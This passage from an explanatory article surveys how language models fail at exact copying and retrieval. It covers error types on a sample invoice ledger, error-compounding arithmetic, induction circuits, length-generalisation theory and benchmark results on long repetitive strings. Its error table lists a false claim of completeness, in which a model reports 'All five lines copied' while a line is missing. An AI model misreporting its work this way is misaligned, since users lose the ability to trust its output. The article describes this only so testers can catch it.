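# Retrieval and copying errors in language models: the risks in practical use and how to test for them

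## Retrieval, copying and the errors to look for

People use language models for clerical work such as finding a clause in a contract, copying invoice numbers from an email into a spreadsheet, or putting a table of constants into a program. The output is right only if it matches the source. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Copying Is Hard* that one incorrect character can stop a program from running or change the meaning of a legal clause.

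Models are worse at copying text than their other abilities might suggest. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then among the leading models, to repeat strings well within their input limits. All three failed on a substantial share of them. The researchers deliberately chose strings full of repeated patterns, so the failure rates don't carry over to ordinary text, but the result shows that strong general ability doesn't guarantee accurate copying.

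### How a model reads and writes

A model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. An invoice number such as INV-4417 may span several tokens, so a model can get only the first half right.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer itself. Anthropic's larger models have a window of one million tokens but write at most 128,000 tokens per request, so they can read a document nearly eight times as long as the longest one they can copy in a single request. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

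To produce a token, a language model uses a mechanism called attention, which assigns a weight to the earlier tokens in the window and draws most heavily on those with large weights. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process, so its own output becomes part of its input. Unlike an ordinary program that copies a list, it has no counter that moves forward after each line. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tested the copying of number lists into code, traces skipped and repeated items to the lack of a counter, because the model must reconstruct its place in the list at every step from the text written so far.

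### Retrieval, search and copying

Retrieval from context means finding and returning the right item from text already in the model's input. Searching an outside database is an earlier step, in which software looks through stored documents and pastes what it finds into the input before the model processes it.

Commercial products often combine placing text in the context window with retrieving it by search. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* says that the first 110,000 tokens of a very long document go into the context window, and the rest goes only into a private search index, from which the software retrieves passages relevant to the question. OpenAI notes that these details may change. If a user asks about an invoice on the last page, the answer therefore depends on the search, and it may be wrong because the model never received the invoice. Spreadsheets are usually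 handled differently, with Python code rather than the model processing the rows. Testers need to know which method the product used for a given file.

Copying means reproducing input content exactly, in the same format or a new one. Wen and colleagues tested both, using plain strings of two symbols and comma-separated measurements that the model had to turn into a Python list. A model that copies well may still retrieve poorly. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave openly available models strings of up to 50 characters. The models copied strings with repeated characters almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked which character stood next to the first or last occurrence of a repeated one.

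### Eight errors on one ledger

Suppose a company asks a model to copy this ledger into a payment file.

| Invoice | Supplier | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV-4417 | Harlow Paper | 1,250.00 | 3 March |
| INV-4418 | Brandt Tools | 480.00 | 5 March |
| INV-4423 | Corvo Freight | 2,175.50 | 9 March |
| INV-4431 | Harlow Paper | 1,250.00 | 17 March |
| INV-4436 | Dunmore Glass | 960.25 | 24 March |

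Harlow Paper appears twice with the same amount, as a supplier with a standing order would. A reader can check the copy without reading every line by counting the lines (five), adding up the amounts (6,115.75) and seeing whether the invoice numbers rise from top to bottom.

| Error | Meaning, and an example | Line count | Total | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | An item that should appear does not: INV-4431 is missing | Catches (4) | Catches (4,865.75) | Misses |
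| Substitution | An item appears with a changed value or wording: INV-4423 has the amount 2,157.50 | Misses | Catches (6,097.75) | Misses |
| Insertion | The output contains something extra: an invented INV-4440 for 480.00 at the end | Catches (6) | Catches (6,595.75) | Misses |
| Duplication | An item appears more often than in the source: INV-4418 twice in a row | Catches (6) | Catches (6,595.75) | Catches |
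| Reordering | The items are right but their sequence is not: INV-4431 stands before INV-4423 | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Misretrieval | The model returns a real item, but not the one requested: INV-4417 as Harlow Paper's invoice of 17 March | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Input truncation | Software cuts the input before the model reads it: the first two lines never arrive | Catches (3) | Catches (4,385.75) | Misses |
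| False claim of completeness | The output lacks INV-4431 but ends with "All five lines copied" | Catches (4) | Catches (4,865.75) | Misses |

Each row contains a single error, which makes the checks look better than they are. Suppose the fourth line of the copy repeats INV-4417 in full and INV-4431 is missing. The copy still has five lines, and because the two Harlow Paper amounts are equal, the total is still 6,115.75. Only the order check fails. Or suppose every invoice number and amount is right, but the first line has the date of INV-4431, 17 March. All three checks pass, and so does a check that every value in the copy occurs somewhere in the ledger.

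Misretrieval is hard to detect for a similar reason. INV-4417 is a real invoice from the right supplier for the right amount, so a reader would have to check the ledger to see that it is the wrong one.

Input truncation comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, files and tools and handles its output. Systems treat over-long input very differently. Anthropic's programming interface rejects it with an error, while chat interfaces may drop the oldest text first. OpenAI's *Module* page on truncation describes two settings. By default the request fails, while the "auto" setting removes items from the beginning of the conversation. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an equivalent setting, under which the software drops the documents it ranks as least relevant. The limit may also be much lower than the model's advertised window. Ollama is a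 common way to run models on one's own machine, and its *Context length* page gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for computers with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory. Reserving room for the answer can reduce the space for input further. In *Why context length matters*, Raschka gives the example of a model with a total limit of 8,192 tokens. If the application reserves 1,500 for the answer, 6,692 remain for the input.

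The line count and the total catch truncation only if the expected figures come from the original file. If the test harness counts the lines after the file has been cut, the expected and actual counts will match even though lines are missing.

A false claim of completeness gets its own row because it discourages people from checking. The model writes "All five lines copied" one token at a time, just as it writes the copied lines. The claim isn't based on a count unless the model has run a counting tool.

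Researchers also classify these errors in other ways. Zhang and colleagues found two main errors in copied passages: a plausible but wrong token partway through, which is a substitution, and text that continues past the end of the requested passage, which counts here as an insertion even though the extra words are real. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, asked models to rewrite meaningless text while replacing certain words, and classified the failures by what went wrong in the process. A model may lose its place and skip, go back or repeat. It may also keep its place but make the wrong replacement, or change a word it should have left alone. This distinction matters for scoring because one lapse can produce many differences. If a copy of the ledger lacks INV-4418, comparing the texts by line number will show four faulty lines for one omission, so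 a scoring program has to align the two texts first.

### What makes an error silent

A silent error leaves the output plausible, with no warning, refusal or visible fault. Haque and colleagues give the example of a program that contains a long list of constants. If the model leaves out three of 100 numbers to be summed, the program still runs because adding the remaining 97 is also a valid calculation.

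Whether an error is silent depends on the surrounding system as much as on the error itself. The missing INV-4431 is silent if the payment file goes straight to the bank, but a program that first compares the total with the accounts would catch it. A check can also miss errors in parts of the output it doesn't cover. An earlier study by Kutomanov scored only the words that the model was supposed to replace. Dipankar Sarkar later analysed the published answers of one model, GPT-4o mini, including only those with their line structure intact. In 66% of the answers where the model had altered some other word, every scored word was correct, so the original scoring found no error.

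Errors are harder to notice in a nearly correct copy than in a failed one. Veitsman and colleagues consider such copies the most difficult for users to spot, and therefore restricted part of their study to outputs of roughly the right length. This is their judgement, not a measurement of real users, but it is plausible. Suppose a user compares 20 randomly chosen lines of a 400-line copy with the source. The user has a 5% chance of finding a single wrong line, but if half the lines are wrong, the chance of missing them all is less than one in a million. Complete failures are similarly easy to detect. When Haque and colleagues asked for 500 numbers, 56.5% of the outputs contained none of them, which a user could have noticed by looking up any one number.

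### The arithmetic of length

The success rate for individual lines differs from the success rate for whole documents. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls the latter sequence fidelity, the probability that an entire output falls within a chosen tolerance of the reference. For an exact copy the tolerance is zero, so a document with one wrong digit fails.

Suppose a model copies each line correctly with probability 0.999, and suppose the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one line makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that a document of *n* lines is free of error is

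P(no error) = 0.999^*n*

If a model copies each line correctly 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of an error-free copy is 99.5% for the five-line ledger, about 67% (0.999^400) for 400 lines and 37% for 1,000 lines. About one in three 400-line copies therefore contains an error. About four in five of those flawed copies have exactly one wrong line, which a spot check is likely to miss. For a 99% chance of a clean 400-line copy, the model could make only about one error in 40,000 lines.

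However, the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and independence is doubtful. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) calls the formula naive because of these assumptions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors cluster and that most tokens are much easier to get right than a few important ones. They therefore dispute a well-known argument of the same form, which holds that a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token answer with only a 37% chance of being correct. They draw on other people's findings and do not fit a model. Their argument is also less reassuring for copying than for prose, because a synonym may leave an essay intact, while a changed digit in an invoice number misdirects the payment.

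The results of Haque and colleagues allow a rough test of whether copying errors are independent. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B each reproduced on average about 99.7% of the numbers in lists of 100. If errors were independent, about 72 or 73% of the lists should have been complete, but the actual figures were 66.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 94.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. So two models with the same accuracy per item can differ greatly in how many usable documents they produce, and a test that reports only the average per item will not show this difference. Accuracy per item also fell with length. A third model, gpt-oss 120B, copied every list of 100 perfectly but averaged 74% of the numbers in lists of 300, and none of the eleven models copied any list of that length completely.

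One possible reason for bunching is that errors stay in the text and affect what follows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula in which each earlier error adds to the chance of failure at later steps, but does not fit it to data. If something like this is true, the risk of error doesn't rise until the first error occurs. The simple formula then still gives the right share of flawless documents, provided that 0.999 is the success rate when there are no earlier errors, but the flawed documents contain more errors than it predicts. Experiments on long lists and repeated edits test more directly whether errors are independent.

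### Kinds of evidence

Theory and studies of model internals can show why a type of error should occur, and for which tasks a given design has no guarantee of working on longer inputs. Finding out how often a particular product will leave out an invoice requires controlled experiments, where the researcher knows the right answer and can change one thing at a time, such as the length of a list or the number of repeated lines. However, the inputs are often artificial, like the patterned strings of Wen and colleagues. Simulated work uses more realistic documents and long chains of tasks, so it can measure how damage builds up from step to step, but the results depend on the choice of tasks and of harness. Reports from real pipelines establish that an error has happened in use, and sometimes what harm it caused. They seldom give a rate, because few people record how many copies were correct,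 and they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

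## What theory and model internals predict

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head has its own weights over the earlier tokens. Copying depends largely on a few heads working in pairs, and how they work explains why repeated text causes errors.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a model has to copy the string D K R M, in which each letter is one token, and has written D K so far. Veitsman and colleagues describe how two heads produce the next letter:

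1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of R therefore holds the record K.
2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, K, with these records. It puts most of its weight on the position whose record is K and copies the token there, which is R.

Once the model has written R, the same steps lead to M. The heads find the right place without counting, because K occurs only once in the source.

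The anti-induction circuit instead copies backwards. Suppose the model is reversing a string and has written M R so far. The anti-induction head attends to the R in the source and copies K, the preceding token recorded at that position, rather than R itself.

Both circuits run into trouble when a token repeats, as K does in D K R K M:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | D | K | R | K | M |
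| Record of the previous token | none | D | K | R | K |

Two positions, R and M, now hold the record K. The model should write R after the first K and M after the second, but the induction head matches the same two positions both times. K is an ambiguous token, which means it occurs several times with different continuations. If the head selects M after the first K, the copy reads D K M, which is an omission. If it selects R after the second K, the copy starts to repeat itself and may loop. Copying backwards is no easier, because the anti-induction head matches two Ks, one with the record D and one with the record R.

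A longer match can settle the matter, since D K and R K are different pairs. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching the last *n* tokens instead of one. Its error rate is then lower than the probability that the source contains the same run of *n* tokens twice. For *L* tokens drawn at random from an alphabet of *A* symbols, that probability is less than

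*L*² / *A*^*n*

For 300 random letters and *n* = 5, this is less than 1%. Jelassi and colleagues also trained a model of about 160 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) to copy random letters, and tested it on strings with duplicate runs. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell once they reached five, so the model seems to have learned to match about five tokens. A large language model may well match longer runs, but it still needs a run that occurs only once.

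In the ledger, a model that matches only Harlow Paper and its amount could equally well copy 3 March or 17 March. To get the date right, it has to match the text as far back as the invoice number.

### Which tasks should work on longer inputs

Transformers can in principle solve all the tasks in the table below at any fixed length. The theory concerns length generalisation, where a model trained on short inputs also succeeds on longer ones. Veitsman and colleagues worked out a prediction for each task. In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and a query token, and must find the query token in the string and return the token next to it.

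| Task | Example | Correct answer | Predicted to generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve right of a unique token | D K R M, query K | R | Yes |
| Retrieve left of a unique token | D K R M, query K | D | Yes |
| Retrieve right of the first occurrence | D K R K M, query K | R | Yes |
| Retrieve left of the first occurrence | D K R K M, query K | D | Yes |
| Retrieve right of the last occurrence | D K R K M, query K | M | No |
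| Retrieve left of the last occurrence | D K R K M, query K | R | No |
| Copy forwards, all tokens unique | D K R M | D K R M | Yes |
| Copy backwards, all tokens unique | D K R M | M R K D | Yes |
| Copy forwards, repeats allowed | D K R K M | D K R K M | No |
| Copy backwards, repeats allowed | D K R K M | M K R K D | No |

All the predictions are the same whether a model copies text forwards or in reverse. Reversing the order of lines is no easier than reversing the order of tokens, because the two tasks are the same when each line is a single token.

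The predictions come from C-RASP[pos], a very small programming language whose operations represent things a transformer can do in the same way on inputs of any length. At each position, a program can check the symbol, look a fixed number of places back, count how many positions so far have some property, and compare or add those counts. It can also use patterns that recur at regular intervals, such as every second position. It can't do arbitrary arithmetic on positions, such as calculating that the 237th token of the copy must come from the 237th token of the source.

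Retrieving the token to the right of a unique K takes a short program, which is the induction circuit in another form:

1. At each position, note which symbol comes immediately before.
2. For every pair of symbols, note whether the two have ever stood side by side in that order.
3. If the query is K, answer with the symbol that has followed K.

To select the first of several Ks, the program needs one more step, which marks every position whose symbol has not occurred before. It then uses only pairs that begin at a marked position. This works because the preceding symbols are enough to determine whether a K is the first.

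The last K is different because whether a K is last depends on what comes after it, and the program has no access to that when it processes the K. At the end of the string, the program can count the Ks, but it can't use the total to pick out one of them. Veitsman and colleagues prove that no C-RASP[pos] program solves the task, since such a program would also solve a problem already known to be impossible in the language.

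In the proof for repeated copying, two people each hold half of the text and must compute the answer together. For any C-RASP[pos] program, the number of bits they need to exchange grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Copying arbitrary text requires them to exchange bits in proportion to the length, because every token carries new information.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) links programs to trained models by proving that if a C-RASP[pos] program exists for a task, a transformer will generalise to longer inputs. The proof assumes an idealised form of training, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as a series of models, trained on ever longer inputs, that settle on one underlying algorithm. There is no matching proof that a model must fail when no such program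 exists, so the evidence for that comes from experiments. For example, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns that C-RASP can express and fell steadily with length for the others.

The theory doesn't predict the length at which errors will begin. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but reports that no general method can compute how long the training examples must be to guarantee success on all longer ones. A company therefore can't use the theory to establish that a model is safe for documents up to, say, 10,000 tokens. Few real documents will qualify for the favourable rows on copying, since even the five-line ledger repeats digits,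 a supplier and an amount.

### Finding the latest value

Last-occurrence retrieval matters in practice because documents contain corrections. If a supplier changes an amount twice in an email thread, the amount to pay is the last one. The task comes from the flip-flop language, which *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced to isolate this kind of memory. A string consists of instructions, each followed by 0 or 1. *w* writes the bit to memory, *i* marks a bit to ignore, and *r* must be followed by the bit last written. After "w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r", the next symbol must be 0.

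Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models appeared to learn the task perfectly, but they made occasional errors on strings of the same length with far more or far fewer "ignore" instructions. The errors followed no obvious pattern, and the researchers call them attention glitches. So a model can fail even when the input is no longer than in training, because the relevant items are spaced differently.

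The errors were also hard to remove. The researchers trained 10,625 transformers with various settings. Forcing attention to concentrate on fewer positions cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but the model sometimes concentrated on the wrong position. Training on the rare kinds of string worked best by a wide margin, but only 6 of 25 training runs produced a model with no detected errors. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a small memory as it reads, answered every test correctly in all 100 runs.

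The lack of a C-RASP[pos] program is one reason the glitches persist. Liu and colleagues suspect that similar glitches cause some of the factual errors large language models make, but they did not test this.

### Tests inside trained models

To test the predictions on a pretrained model, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on each task separately. The training inputs were up to 100 tokens long and the test inputs 101 to 200. For copying, these lengths include both the source and the copy, so the longest training source was about 50 tokens. GPT-2 learns a separate code for each position and would fail trivially at positions it had not been trained on. The researchers therefore shifted the training strings by random amounts to cover every position up to 200. In the retrieval tests, they also placed every occurrence of the query token in the first half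 of the string, far from where the model had to answer.

The results matched the table. On the longer inputs, the model kept perfect accuracy on the six tasks with a C-RASP[pos] program, but its accuracy fell on the other four, even though it had learned all ten on the training data.

The theory fits much less well before fine-tuning. Pretrained models were consistently better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and at copying forwards than backwards, though the theory predicts no difference. Their results on short repeated strings, described earlier, also differ from the table: they copied well but did badly at first-occurrence retrieval. These results are compatible with the theory because it covers only what a model can learn in a form that carries over to longer inputs, not what general training has already taught it or how well it does on short strings.

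The gap between left and right largely disappeared after fine-tuning, and the researchers traced the gap to the induction and anti-induction circuits. They gave models 100 random strings of lower-case letters, with no repeats, to copy forwards or backwards. They disabled one circuit at a time by blocking information passing from each source token to the next, but only where that circuit's heads used it. Disabling the induction heads greatly reduced forward copying accuracy but hardly changed backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. In the fine-tuned models, disabling the relevant heads reduced accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning on forward copying had strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying had strengthened the anti-induction heads.

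This is good evidence that the circuits cause successful copying, since the researchers intervened on them rather than only observing them. But the strings had no repeats, so the experiment doesn't show directly what the heads do when a match is ambiguous.

The fine-tuning test also covered only one model, which is small by current standards. The formal guarantee covers models that number their positions, as GPT-2 does, or that use no position encoding, but most leading models use rotary position encoding. Veitsman and colleagues trained small rotary models from scratch and found broadly the same pattern, except that models trained directly on unique copying did not generalise perfectly. The researchers got the predicted result only by repeatedly applying a model trained on single-token retrieval. They also leave open whether length generalisation matters much for large models, whose training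 already includes very long texts.

### Position or context

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on its position. When an attention head compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are. This makes it easy for a head to attend to a token at a fixed distance, such as five places back.

When a model copies a source of *n* tokens, each token of the copy stands about *n* places after its original, so no fixed distance works for every source. Wen and colleagues argue that training therefore favours a context-based method, because it is easier than working out the model's position in the copy and going to the same position in the source. The context-based method looks for a stretch of source text that resembles the last few tokens of the copy and continues from there, as the induction circuit does. It works for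 a source of any length, but only if the stretch is unique.

Two theorems support this. The first shows that a one-layer transformer cannot copy every string of up to five tokens drawn from two symbols if its position encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE does. The second shows that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy such strings by position, up to a length that depends on how large its internal weights may become. Position-based copying is therefore possible in a model with several layers, which leaves the question of why training doesn't produce it reliably. The second theorem is compatible with C-RASP[pos], because a longer source requires larger weights and no single solution works for all lengths.

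Experiments with small models point to a mixture of the two methods. Models that had learned to copy uniformly random strings perfectly did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common than the other, which made repeats more frequent. Training on the uneven strings fixed this, but not for strings longer than those in training. Wen and colleagues also examined the attention weights of a two-layer model during a failed copy. Some weight in the first layer went to the fixed markers around the source, which could help the model work out its position. Other weight followed the pattern of an induction head. In the final layer, the head attended to the correct source token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby.

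Such a mixture would explain why longer inputs and more repetition both reduce accuracy, as they do in the frontier models Wen and colleagues tested. However, the attention weights come from a tiny model, and the researchers acknowledge there is still no full theory of why multi-layer models with RoPE fail to copy.

### Models with a fixed memory

A transformer keeps information about every token in its window, so its memory grows with the input. Some designs save memory and computing time by keeping a summary of fixed size, which they update with each token. They include the LSTM and newer state space models such as Mamba. Jelassi and colleagues showed that such a model can't copy more than its memory can hold. Two different sources that leave the memory in the same state must lead to the same output, so at least one of the copies is wrong. If the memory can take *S* different states, and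 the source consists of *L* random tokens from an alphabet of *A* symbols, then

P(error) ≥ 1 − *S* / *A*^*L*

In principle, a memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but in practice the models fell short much earlier. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words of ordinary text made copying harder for both types of model, but much more so for Mamba, which could no longer copy any string of 300 tokens. Ordinary prose is predictable, so it takes less memory to store. Invoice numbers are much less predictable, so a model that copies prose well may still make errors when copying a ledger.

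The order of the input matters too. Small models of this type generalised perfectly to longer texts when the search key came before the text, since they could ignore everything that didn't match. They did poorly beyond their training lengths when the key came after the text. A user who wants one invoice could therefore help such a model by putting the request before the text, but this doesn't help with copying a whole document.

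Neither design is better at every task. The LSTM solved the flip-flop task without error, but models of its type do worst at copying long strings, because a small memory can hold one bit but not a whole text. Jelassi and colleagues recommend combining a fixed-size memory with some form of attention.

### Two proposed remedies

Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, a method that gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the source is on one line and the copy on a later one, each copied token has the same column as its original, or one that differs by a fixed amount. The column distance between them no longer depends on the length of the source, and a single layer is enough for copying.

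A small one-layer model trained only on copying made perfect copies at more than 1,000 times the training length. The researchers also pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on uneven two-symbol strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of exact copies for the largest model. The fine-tuning did not include the recursive strings, which contain many nested repeats.

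| Test length (tokens) | Uneven strings, RoPE | Uneven strings, 2D-RoPE | Recursive strings, RoPE | Recursive strings, 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.8 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 98.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| 8,000 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 0.0 | 87.3 |

The first row shows the effect of repetition separately from that of length. At 1,000 tokens, the RoPE model copied nearly all the uneven strings but only about a fifth of the recursive ones. The new encoding, 2D-RoPE, removed that difference without clearly reducing general ability. Average scores on common-sense tests were 46.8% with 2D-RoPE and 45.9% with RoPE, although the smallest 2D-RoPE model scored a point lower than its RoPE counterpart.

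The method depends on line breaks. When the researchers replaced the line break between source and copy with another character, most of the benefit disappeared. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns where rows should begin, still generalised to longer strings. Documents with many lines may raise a further problem. In a copy of a 400-line ledger, each line is about 400 rows below its original, so the distance again depends on the document's length, now counted in rows. The proofs cover only single-line sources.

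Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, locate the difficulty in a different part of the model. An ordinary model ends in an output layer that assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, even when the right token is already in the input. They add a copy head, which points to an earlier position and proposes the token found there. The probability of each possible next token *v* then combines the two:

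P(*v*) = (1 − λ) × P_output(*v*) + λ × P_copy(*v*), where λ = *c* × (1 − *s*)

Here *c* is the probability that the output layer assigns to copying, and *s* is the share of the copy head's weight that goes to a "nothing to copy" option. If *c* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, the copy head contributes 81% of the weight in the next-token prediction. The model learns when to copy from ordinary training, without labelled examples of copying.

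Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. In one test, they hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the length used in training, and asked for it. The copy head raised the average score from 49.7% to 54.8% in a model with full attention, and from 14.3% to 99.4% in a model whose ordinary layers could attend to only the last 256 tokens. Questions that needed facts from two paragraphs remained difficult, and the short-window model with a copy head answered 34% of these questions correctly when 500 irrelevant paragraphs were added.

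The copy head also seems to take over work from the induction circuit. On short repeated sequences, Godey and Artzi counted 4 induction heads in the models with a copy head and 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. They attribute most of the copy head's benefit to its effect on training. They found that the output layer passes less than 1% of the strength of the training signal back to the rest of the model, whereas the copy head passes back up to 85% near the start of a text. When they blocked the signal through the copy head, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that process single bytes, and so choose among only 257 symbols, gained nothing from a copy head.

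Their test of exact repetition complicates the C-RASP[pos] predictions. It used a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, well within the training length, the ordinary full-attention model predicted the second half worse than uniform guessing would. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, only about 2% of the tokens in the first half would have occurred twice by chance, so the task was very nearly unique copying. In theory, unique copying is learnable at every length, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model had not learned this task from ordinary pretraining. With a copy head, the model predicted the repetition almost perfectly.

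For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about how well a model copies repeated text. When two positions have the same surrounding tokens, a copy head still has to select the right one. This rarely happens with random tokens, but it happens constantly in the recursive strings used by Wen and colleagues. Neither group reports results for its remedy in a model with more than 1.7 billion parameters.

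## Experiments on exact copying

If models copy by matching the last few tokens, they should struggle with repetitive text but copy ordinary prose easily, because most stretches of several words in it occur only once. Results from experiments with pretrained models mostly fit this prediction. But models have also failed to copy long lists of numbers with no repeats, and these failures need another explanation.

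### Prose and Lorem Ipsum

Veitsman and colleagues found near-perfect forward copying in Llama and Qwen models on strings of up to 50 characters, so they moved on to passages of about 500 tokens. To check that their instructions worked, they first had the models copy 500 passages from research papers posted in April 2025, which were probably too recent to be in the training data. Even the smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, copied every passage exactly, including those with equations.

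The models began making errors when the researchers switched to Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. The researchers generated 1,500 paragraphs from a single base text by shuffling the words within sentences and repeating some words and sentences. A typical paragraph had about 500 tokens but only about 72 different ones, of which roughly 32 were ambiguous.

The researchers located the start of each error by aligning the copy with the source using the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, a method from biology for comparing protein sequences. It pairs matching tokens and marks the rest as inserted, missing or changed. The last matching token before an error shows where the copy went wrong. In every model tested, this token was almost always ambiguous.

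In one case, the source ended with "dolorem tempora magnam" and a full stop, but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. When the model reached the final "magnam", it wrote "velit" instead of the full stop and continued through a second copy of the last sentence before stopping. This single error added 14 tokens. In other cases, the model never returned to the source text.

An induction circuit would make this kind of error, but many errors would probably follow an ambiguous token by chance, which makes the link less certain. A token has to occur at least twice to be ambiguous, so ambiguous tokens probably fill well over half the positions in a paragraph. Veitsman and colleagues report how many different tokens of each kind there were, but not how many positions they filled.

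The study also doesn't estimate how often models make such errors. The researchers analysed only copies of roughly the right length and don't report what share of those contained a mistake.

### Copying a list in reverse

The same study tested whether the order of the output matters in a realistic task. Programmers use the software Git to record each change to a program as a "commit", with an identifying code and a short message. Veitsman and colleagues generated 18,000 histories of 10 to 25 commits, with the newest first. With one prompt, the model had to list the commits to undo, in the order given. With the other, it had to list the commits to apply to a different version of the program, from oldest to newest.

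Llama-3 models copied lines almost perfectly in the original order and less accurately in reverse order. The theory of length generalisation predicts no such difference, but the result fits the researchers' finding that pretrained models have weaker circuits for copying backwards. The task tests those circuits only partly, because the model still copies each line forwards and jumps back only at the end of a line.

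The result also comes from a single family of models. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even with five commits, so the researchers left them out. Still, the result is a reason to have a program do the sorting when someone needs a list of bank transactions in reverse order.

### Strings of two symbols

Wen and colleagues tested much stronger models on much more repetitive text. Between 11 and 14 June 2026, they gave copying tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

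They used two kinds of string. To make a recursive string, a program starts with one symbol, then repeatedly adds a random symbol and a second copy of everything so far:

0 → 0 1 0 → 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 → …

A complete string of 4,095 symbols consists of two identical halves of 2,047 symbols each, with one symbol between them. Each half is built the same way from two identical quarters, and so on. Almost any stretch that the model tries to match therefore occurs in several places.

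In the uneven strings, each symbol was an "a" with probability 95% and a "b" otherwise. The chance that five symbols in a row are all "a" is 0.95^5, or 77%, so the last few symbols are little help in finding the model's place in the source. In effect, the model has to count the "a"s between one "b" and the next.

The researchers generated 50 strings of each kind in each of five length bands, from 128–255 symbols up to 2,048–4,095. They chose symbols that each model reads as a single token, such as 000 and 111 for GPT-5.5, so the errors can't come from the way a model splits up long runs of digits. A copy counted as correct only if every symbol matched.

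Accuracy fell with length for all five models, often to well below 50%. Wen and colleagues chart each model's results without giving exact figures, but with only 50 strings per band, small differences between models could be due to chance. If a model copies 25 of 50 strings correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 64%.

Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, still failed to copy reliably after being fine-tuned on 200,000 examples of uneven strings. The training strings had at most about 1,000 symbols, while the longest test strings had about four times as many. The small models with ordinary position encoding also failed beyond their training length.

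### Measurements in a Python list

The second task is closer to office work. The model receives comma-separated measurements from a simulated experiment, such as the swings of a pendulum, and has to write them as a Python list. Wen and colleagues generated 50 lists each of 200, 300, 400 and 500 values, all rounded to two decimal places. The scoring program compared only the numbers. All five models made errors, and accuracy again fell as the lists grew longer.

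Each list in the test data repeats a cycle of 2 to 10 values exactly, so a list of 500 values with a cycle of 10 contains the same ten numbers 50 times. A model that continues the pattern gets every value right, but the last few values don't show where the list ends. Many of the faulty copies may therefore have the right values but the wrong length. Wen and colleagues don't break the errors down by type, so their results can't confirm this. If so, counting the values would catch most of the errors.

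Real measurements usually contain some noise, so they rarely repeat exactly for hundreds of values. The task shows that a leading model can fail at a simple change of format, but its failure rate wouldn't apply to a typical laboratory file.

### More repetition at the same length

In the tests above, longer strings also contained more repeats. To separate the two, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the amount of repetition. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols until it filled the string, then switched each symbol to the other one with a fixed probability *p*. The expected share of blocks of *m* symbols that stay intact is

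(1 − *p*)^*m*

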